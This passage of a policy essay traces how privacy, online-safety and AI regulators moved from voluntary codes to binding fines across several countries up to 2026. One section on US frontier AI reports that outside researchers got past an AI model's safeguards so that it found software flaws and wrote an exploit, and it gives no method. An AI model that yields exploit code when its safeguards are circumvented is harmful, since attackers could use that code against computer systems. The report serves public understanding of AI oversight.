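Parliament left that power out of the Privacy Act 2020. From 1 December 2020 the commissioner could issue compliance notices, which are binding instructions that the tribunal can enforce. The commissioner issued the first to the country's central bank in 2021, after hackers broke into a file-sharing system it used. The Act also explicitly covers foreign companies doing business in New Zealand, which answers Facebook's objection. But the fine for disobeying a notice or hiding a serious data breach is at most NZ$10,000, and only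 a criminal court can impose it.

That is about a seventeenth of what the credit union had to pay one woman. It might trouble a small business such as a dental practice, but for a larger company the burden of a notice is the publicity and the changes it must make. Edwards became Britain's Information Commissioner in 2022, with power to fine up to 4% of turnover, and used that power sparingly. Michael Webster, his successor in New Zealand, has also asked for a proper system of civil penalties.

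### Armed, replaced or left alone

When an ombudsman-style office needs stronger powers, legislators can grant them, as Quebec and Australia did. They can also give the office's work to a new body, as Canada's federal government proposes, or leave the office more or less as it is, as New Zealand has done and Canada's Parliament has done for the past 43 years.

Scale and timing seem to explain what happened in Australia better than any long campaign does. Breaches at two well-known companies each affected over a third of the population, at a time when the government could legislate immediately. Canada's commissioners had a better-argued case and nearly 15 years of expert support, but their bills repeatedly ran out of parliamentary time.

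Pressure from Europe was weak. To receive Europeans' data freely, a country needs an independent authority with adequate powers, yet in January 2024 the European Commission renewed its approval of Canada and New Zealand even though their commissioners could not fine anyone. Australia, which set the highest maximum penalty of the three, has no such approval to lose.

Giving the existing office the power to punish keeps its staff, case files and working relationships in place, and the new powers can start as soon as the law does. Replacing it with a new regulator gives legislators a body designed to punish, but for several years companies would still face the old regulator under a law that the government has already called outdated. The Privacy Commissioner would then go back to supervising federal departments, the job his office had in 1983 and the one that best suits a parliamentary ombudsman.

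## 2015 to 2026: online safety moves from voluntary codes to fines

Regulators of online content got the power to fine much sooner than privacy offices did. In Canada, the proposed digital safety commission would have this power from the start, while the Privacy Commissioner still lacks it. Australia, Germany, the European Union and Britain first relied on social media companies to act voluntarily, but each passed a law with fines within seven years.

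| Place | Voluntary stage | Law with fines passed | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | July 2015: complaints scheme with a voluntary tier | Mid-2021 | October 2023: A$610,500, X |
| Germany | December 2015: promise to remove hate speech | June 2017 | July 2019: €2m, Facebook |
| European Union | September 2018: disinformation code | October 2022 | December 2025: €120m, X |
| Britain | April 2017: Parliament requires a voluntary code | October 2023 | October 2025: £20,000, 4chan |

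Only Australia's regulator began as something like an ombudsman's office. Elsewhere, companies first made voluntary promises, and later laws gave enforcement to existing bodies.

### Australia: from two tiers to an age limit

The Children's eSafety Commissioner opened in July 2015 to handle complaints about the cyberbullying of children. The commissioner's powers depended on which of two tiers a platform belonged to. Twitter, Snapchat and others volunteered for the first tier, where the commissioner could only ask them to take a post down. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were in the second, where she could issue binding notices and seek penalties in court. If a first-tier company kept ignoring requests, the minister could move it to the second tier.

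This scheme followed the enforcement pyramid almost exactly, and it worked within its limits. Platforms generally removed posts when the commissioner asked, and in its early years the office did not need a binding notice to get a bullying post taken down. But the scheme protected only children, and it dealt with posts one at a time, after the harm had happened. A review for the government, published in February 2019, recommended a single, broader law that would make platforms act earlier. A month later a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than three weeks after that, Australia's Parliament made it a crime for platforms to leave such footage up.

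The Online Safety Act 2021 abolished the tiers. Since January 2022 the commissioner has been able to order any platform to remove seriously abusive material, including abuse of adults, within 24 hours. She can also require companies to explain how they deal with particular harms. In February 2023 she used this second power to ask Twitter what it was doing about child sexual abuse material, and it left some questions unanswered. In October she issued the first fine, charging the company, by then called X, A$610,500.

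X refused to pay. It argued that the commissioner had addressed the notice to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. before the answers were due. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did the appeal judges in July 2025, by which time X had spent 21 months disputing whether it had to answer. X has had more success in other cases. In 2024 a judge declined to extend an order requiring it to hide video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide, not only from Australians. In August 2026 the court held that a platform cannot belong to two categories of service at once, so only one safety standard can apply to it, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026).

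The larger penalties came with the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025. A court can order a platform to pay up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them from holding accounts. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum to A$99 million. Platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026), but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought too many children were still on social media.

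The commissioner's own survey supports him. The share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% around the start of the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), but 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks. Children can often use a platform without an account, and the law does not forbid it. The fall of about a fifth in four months is a real change, though children may be reluctant to admit to an account they are not supposed to have. It also makes the 5 million figure look less impressive, because Australia has only about two million children of those ages, so many of the removed accounts were probably duplicates or dormant.

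The June bill would also let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). This power may matter more than the doubled maximum fine. The legal test is whether a company's steps were reasonable, and the commissioner will struggle to prove that they weren't without the company's own records. Evidence raises p in the deterrence condition, the chance that the company pays, which may be quite low for a new offence that no court has yet interpreted.

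### Germany: two years from promise to law

After anti-refugee posts spread on German social media in 2015, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, called in the companies. That December, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and delete whatever broke German law. Incitement to hatred and Holocaust denial were already crimes in Germany, so the promise covered only how quickly and reliably the companies acted.

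German justice minister Heiko Maas had jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded youth protection body, test whether the platforms removed criminal posts. Its staff reported posts as ordinary users would and counted how many disappeared. Facebook removed 46% in 2016 and 39% in early 2017, Twitter removed 1% both times, and YouTube improved from 10% to 90%.

These figures were unusually useful because an outsider had produced them and anyone could understand them. YouTube had more or less done what it promised, so the voluntary approach had not failed everywhere, but a law would have to cover all three companies. Maas published the second set of results on 14 March 2017 together with a draft law, and the Bundestag passed the Network Enforcement Act on 30 June, less than three months before a federal election.

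Germany's Network Enforcement Act covered social networks with more than two million registered users there. They had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, and report regularly on how they handled complaints. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million, but only for a systematic failure, not for a single wrong decision about a post.

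The office used the power sparingly. Its first fine, in July 2019, was €2 million against Facebook, equal to about 20 minutes of the company's 2018 revenue. Facebook had put the official complaint form where few users would find it and reported only 1,704 complaints for the first half of 2018, while YouTube reported about 215,000. The fine was for the misleading report, not for leaving up hate speech. Facebook contested it and later paid. In October 2022 the office fined the messaging service Telegram €5.1 million for having no proper complaint channel and no contact in Germany. Officials could not deliver the papers to Telegram's address in Dubai and had to publish a notice instead.

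Germany repealed the law's main provisions in May 2024 to make way for the EU's Digital Services Act. In more than six years, the office never imposed a fine close to the maximum, and nobody repeated the 2017 test in a way that would show whether the law had improved removals.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of a law helped. In May 2016 the same companies and Microsoft had signed a similar code with the European Commission, which also had outsiders test whether they followed it. Across the EU, the share of reported posts that were removed rose from 28% in the first round of tests to 70% by January 2018, while Germany was legislating and the Commission was warning that it might do the same. By 2022 the rate had fallen to about 64%.

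### The EU: how a voluntary code becomes evidence

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's code on disinformation in autumn 2018, before the European Parliament elections. They promised, among other things, to label political adverts and close fake accounts, and they reported on their own performance. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found that signatories defined terms differently, applied the commitments unevenly and gave researchers too little data to check the reports.

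Most disinformation is legal, so the EU could not simply order platforms to delete it, as Germany had done with hate speech. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, instead regulates how the largest platforms manage risks. The code fits into it as follows:

1. The Act places a broad duty on every platform or search engine that reaches about 10% of the EU's population each month. It must assess the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
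2. Companies and other groups write a code that sets out more specific steps. The Commission and a board of national regulators decide whether it meets the Act's conditions. A platform can still choose whether to sign.
3. A platform that signs must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether it has kept its commitments.
4. If the Commission investigates, it can accept compliance with the code as a suitable way to reduce the risk. It can also take into account that a platform refused to join without a proper explanation.

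Signing the code does not prove that a platform complies with the EU's Digital Services Act, and leaving the code is legal. But a platform outside it has to show by other means that its measures are adequate, and faces fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it can't. The EU later used much the same design for its code of practice for AI models.

The companies rewrote the disinformation code in 2022 with this role in mind, and it took effect under the Act on 1 July 2025. Platforms can choose which commitments to accept, which weakens the arrangement. Twitter left the code altogether in May 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into search results or YouTube.

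Twitter's departure did not lead directly to its fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission hits Elon Musk’s social network X with €120 million fine*, breaks this into €45 million for selling blue ticks that had once marked verified accounts, €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data, and €35 million for an inadequate public register of adverts. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, adds that some information in the register was wrong. An EU official said the case took two years because it had to be strong enough to survive a lawsuit. That wait was still about half the average for the ten largest Irish privacy cases.

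X sued, but this delays payment less than an appeal in Ireland does. A company that challenges a Commission fine must either pay in the meantime or provide a financial guarantee, which ensures that the money is still available if the company loses. Accounts differ on which X chose. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed payment, while Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* reports that the Commission declined to say.

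The fourth test, a change in conduct, is still unresolved. In March 2026 X offered to change its blue tick, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). In July the Commission accepted a separate plan for adverts and research data. The plan requires X to improve its advert register and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public posts. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, so the first good evidence of whether the fine worked will come more than three years after the case began.

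Larger fines followed quickly. The Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for poorly assessing how illegal products on its site could harm consumers. In July it fined AliExpress €550 million over counterfeit and unsafe goods, the largest penalty under the Act to that date, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026).

Temu's fine over the quality of its risk assessment did not end its dispute with the Commission. On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan and gave it four months to carry it out, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). Temu has to base its risk assessment on evidence from its own marketplace and check that its safeguards work. Three weeks later the Commission issued a new preliminary finding that Temu was failing to stop the sale of illegal and unsafe products, as Euronews' *EU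 warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026) reports.

The Commission has since turned to bigger companies. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in November and Meta on 3 December. European Commission (2026) gives no figure for a possible TikTok fine. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta let scam adverts gather billions of views in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta can still reply. The maximum fine would be 6% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, or around $12 billion.

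### Britain: Ofcom's fines and the companies that ignore them

Britain's voluntary stage ended partly because few companies came to talks with the government. The Digital Economy Act 2017 had told ministers to write a voluntary code of practice for social media companies. In 2018 the minister responsible, Matt Hancock, invited 14 of them to talks and four came, which he said gave him a "big impetus" to legislate. The Act had also required pornography sites to check ages, with fines for those that refused, but the government never brought that part into force and dropped it in 2019, so it failed the first of the four tests, that a power be in law and in force.

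Ofcom, which already regulated television and telephones, began regulating video-sharing platforms based in Britain in November 2020. It could fine them up to 5% of revenue, but it relied mostly on persuasion. The video site BitChute, for example, strengthened its terms and moderation after Ofcom pressed it. Ofcom imposed its first substantial fine under these rules in July 2024, when it fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate data about the app's parental controls.

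The Online Safety Act 2023 extended Ofcom's reach to any service with a significant number of British users, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as having complied, a stronger assurance than the EU gives signatories of its codes. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July.

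Ofcom began with pornography sites, opening its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* in January 2025. Its first fine under the Act went to 4chan, an American message board, for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay the £20,000 penalty. It and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a court in Washington, arguing that the regulator's demands violated the American right to free speech.

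By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains why in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Most of the early targets were small foreign sites with no assets in Britain. To collect a fine, Ofcom has to find the people behind the site, sometimes through registers that record almost nothing, and then persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

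Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay their fines, since they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. That prediction has not yet been properly tested. Ofcom opened an investigation into the company behind Pornhub only in September 2026 (Ofcom, 2026).

Yet some sites have changed without paying a fine. In September Ofcom fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, but the site had introduced age checks by then, according to Ofcom (2026). Other services have blocked British visitors. These sites probably changed because Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to cut them off. They could then lose all their income from British customers.

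This power applies only while the breach continues, so a site that adds age checks or blocks British users can leave its fine unpaid without facing such an order. A blocked site can also reopen easily. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone, and in advance against sites that might return. He also wants orders to cover copies of a blocked site automatically. These changes are sensible, though a court might well find the first disproportionate, because it would collect a debt by cutting off a site that now obeys the law.

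Ofcom has gone back to something close to persuasion with X. X has agreed to report every quarter on what it does when users flag suspected hate or terror content, and it submitted its first report in October 2026, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom is still investigating X separately over its chatbot Grok.

### Why it took years rather than decades

When the EU drafted the Digital Services Act, it could draw on the GDPR's turnover-based fines and its own long practice in competition cases, whereas Hesse's parliament had no earlier data protection law to copy in 1970. Britain gave enforcement of its new law to a regulator that had been fining broadcasters for years. Neither the EU nor Britain had to build an enforcement staff from nothing or turn an office of mediators into one.

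The harm was also easier to see and to campaign against. In Britain, much of the pressure came from the family of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after viewing large amounts of self-harm material online. Australia's Parliament passed the under-16 ban about a week after receiving the bill. The German law and the disinformation code arose from concerns about refugees and elections rather than children's safety, but children's safety has since become central in Brussels too. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, identifies children's safety and addictive design as themes of that year's cases.

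A handful of companies carried most of the traffic, so a government could measure whether they kept their promises. Jugendschutz.net only had to report posts and wait to see how the companies responded. A privacy office that supervises every shop and bank in a country would struggle to run such a test.

However, all four of these cases moved from voluntary codes to fines, so they make the change look more inevitable than it is. New Zealand's 2022 social media code is still voluntary, and the government abandoned plans for a binding law in 2024.

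### Free speech and Washington

The most serious objection to these laws is that they encourage platforms to delete posts when in doubt, because a platform can be fined for leaving an illegal post up but usually risks nothing by deleting a lawful one. Within days of Germany's deadlines taking effect, for example, Twitter suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for parodying a far-right politician. But in the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of what users reported under the German law and Twitter about 11%, so neither was deleting everything on demand. However, these figures don't show how many of the removed posts were legal.

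Later laws partly addressed the objection. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and let the user appeal. Before their bill passed, British ministers dropped a proposed duty covering content that was legal but harmful to adults. Australia still dealt with the objection case by case. In July 2025 a tribunal cancelled the commissioner's order to hide a post on X that insulted a transgender man, because the post did not meet the law's definition of abuse.

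The American government's objection is broader. The day before the Commission fined X, Vice President JD Vance wrote that the company was in trouble for "not engaging in censorship". The decision doesn't support that claim, since it concerned blue ticks, an advertising register and researchers' access to data, which have little to do with which opinions X allows. But the Commission was also investigating how X handles illegal content, and his complaint has more basis there. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton, who had championed the Act, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

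In September 2026 the US government asked to join X's case at the EU's General Court, the first challenge to a fine under the Act to reach that court. The government's argument is mostly about jurisdiction. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses the Commission of extending its jurisdiction to American companies that do not operate in Europe. It objects in particular that the Commission treated Elon Musk and his unrelated businesses as part of the "provider" of X, and cited the turnover of everything he controls as one possible basis for the fine.

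The court's ruling will affect companies other than X. When European privacy regulators made Ireland take account of the whole Facebook group's turnover, that group was a single corporation, whereas Musk's companies are separate businesses that share an owner. If the court accepts his position, the maximum fine for a company will depend on how its owner has arranged his holdings. If it sides with the Commission, revenue from Musk's rocket business could raise the maximum fine for his social network.

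Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Act does not single out American companies. Nearly half the companies with services on the Commission's list of the largest platforms are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the fines on Temu and AliExpress were both larger than X's. It is harder to say whether American pressure kept X's fine down. AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, a much bigger company, and a Commission official told Euronews that the amount for X reflected "proportionality". A final decision against Meta would be better evidence, because the Commission would have to set a fine for an American company that could afford a very large one.

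## 2023 to 2026: AI safety institutes and American law

Regulation of advanced AI also began with promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to look for dangers in their models, such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The commitments would last until a law covered the same issues, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them in the meantime.

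In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework naming the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

### Testing by invitation

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Both institutes hired researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 the American institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

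An AI safety institute can examine a model only with the developer's permission. It can report its findings to the developer and its own government, but it cannot delay a launch or order a repair. A classic ombudsman has more power, because she can open a case uninvited and demand documents.

Developers still have good reasons to let government testers examine their models. The testers have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily get, and a company can cite their work when it launches a model. These reasons are weakest for a developer that expects bad results. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that voluntary testing in general cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

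### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) was the first comprehensive check. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

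Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting, and a company that protects its weights well has a reason not to disclose how. Some signatories hardly train models, so the commitment to protect weights suited them poorly. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

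The lack of evidence is a weakness of the arrangement, though, because nobody outside an AI company can test its security the way jugendschutz.net tested Facebook's promise on hate speech. The public may first learn of a security failure from a theft.

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted 12 companies that had published one, out of 20 that had signed by then. The companies choose what goes into these documents, which can be as thin as the privacy notices that American websites posted around 2000.

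### New names in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber and biological dangers. The department also told it to evaluate foreign models and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Neither institute had any legal powers, so these changes removed none.

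Britain's Labour Party had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the promise in vaguer terms. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government postponed the bill, and none had appeared by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the institute was still testing models by invitation, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists it among the bodies that had tried to defeat the safeguards on the company's newest model.

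### California and New York write the first penalties

American states moved first. According to Alston & Bird, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

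| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | The Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek a penalty | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court |
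| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws put their heaviest duties on large developers. California sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, according to Davis Polk, large developers must publish, implement and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents.

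This turns the Seoul promise into a legal duty. Like the FTC's privacy cases, it holds a company to what it has published, but here a large AI developer cannot avoid the duty by publishing nothing. The developer can still weaken the duty by writing a vague framework.

In the first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it did not require those safeguards for that model. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and no lawsuit appears to have followed. New York cannot impose penalties under its law before 2027.

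The penalty caps are very small compared with the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes and $3 million about every two hours. A fine at the GDPR's cap of 4% of annual revenue would be $520 million. Even for the smallest company that California counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Delaying a new model by a day could easily cost a company more than that.

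Per-violation penalties can add up, as they might have for Facebook, but a disclosure law creates far fewer possible violations because a company publishes one framework and files a handful of reports.

California and New York both considered larger penalties than they enacted. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and New York's legislature first passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the New York bill lacked specificity, and her amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

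New York's choice of regulator may matter more than the size of its fines. The state created a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises and fines banks. Britain similarly gave online safety to Ofcom, an existing regulator. The New York department can examine developers and write rules that make their duties more precise, while the attorney general sues over missed reports and false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on two state offices that have many other responsibilities.

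Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### June 2026: a voluntary framework, then an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could

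- ask whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; and
- help choose which partners would get it early.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other dangers, such as the ability to help design a virus, do not count toward coverage. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. It does not mention CAISI, although the agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, which includes CAISI.

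On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody.

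The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Commerce's letter gave no technical reasons, so the public has little evidence to weigh against it.

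On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a common industry standard.

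OpenAI also deferred to the government, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration approved in July.

### A licence without a licensing law

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare. He makes the full case in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it first, and in practice decides when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that saw Fable 5 disappear is unlikely to refuse a request. The view extends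 beyond Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its launch.

However, OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step, and two companies' experience over one summer is a small sample. A real licensing system would also give companies more protection. Sweden's Data Inspection Board, for example, granted or refused permission under a statute, and organisations knew they had to apply. An American developer in 2026 can't read the rules and has no clear way to appeal.

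Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about who holds the power. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. A secret process could also favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or let one political party use a new model before an election while denying it to the other. Conner presents both as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. The libertarian Cato Institute also objected to the lack of a reasoned and open process, and concluded that Congress should legislate.

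### Is an export control a set of teeth?

Commerce relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence where its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce has used similar "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to China.

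The letter was new in treating the use of a model as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model itself. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power. The second ground also concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner.

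The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to it starts to look like transferring technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Export rules restrict sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, but those restrictions already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

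No court settled the matter that month. A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

On the four tests, the export order is almost the reverse of an Irish privacy fine. Ireland's power to fine rests on clear law, but companies have paid half a percent of what they owe. Commerce used a legally doubtful power three days after a launch, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. Anthropic changed its safeguards in under three weeks, and a competitor changed its release plans. The order cost Anthropic more each day it lasted, unlike a fine under appeal.

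Those results, however, came from the Commerce Department, not from its safety centre, CAISI. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Their work may have helped to end the ban. But CAISI cannot impose or lift such a ban, and the warning that led to this one came from another company.

The power is also poorly suited to safety. It concerns foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality could have gone on selling a dangerous model to 340 million Americans. It would do little about an accident inside a laboratory whose staff were all American. The same rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, which probably puts a model that anyone can download out of reach. When a minor weakness and a catastrophic one can both lead to a worldwide shutdown, companies learn little about which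 risks matter. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator with only a drastic sanction would rarely dare to use it. Commerce did use it, and because it lacked milder steps, it issued an order that many people thought excessive.

The FTC also had to stretch an old ban on deception to cover privacy, but courts and companies had decades to get used to the broader meaning. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the Fable order "a standardless export letter". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic took the same position on the day it lost its two best models.

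### The bills before Congress

A lasting power to stop a model would need a statute. Just Security argued in June that the courts would quickly block any licensing scheme that lacked one. Members of Congress from both parties have drafted bills, but they disagree about how much power to give, who should have it, and what should happen to the state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes this as a compromise by Trahan, who had strongly supported more oversight. The draft covers much besides safety, including AI lessons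 in schools. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the executive order. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced by late July, might become the first comprehensive federal framework for these models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

In the Senate, members of both parties spent September negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

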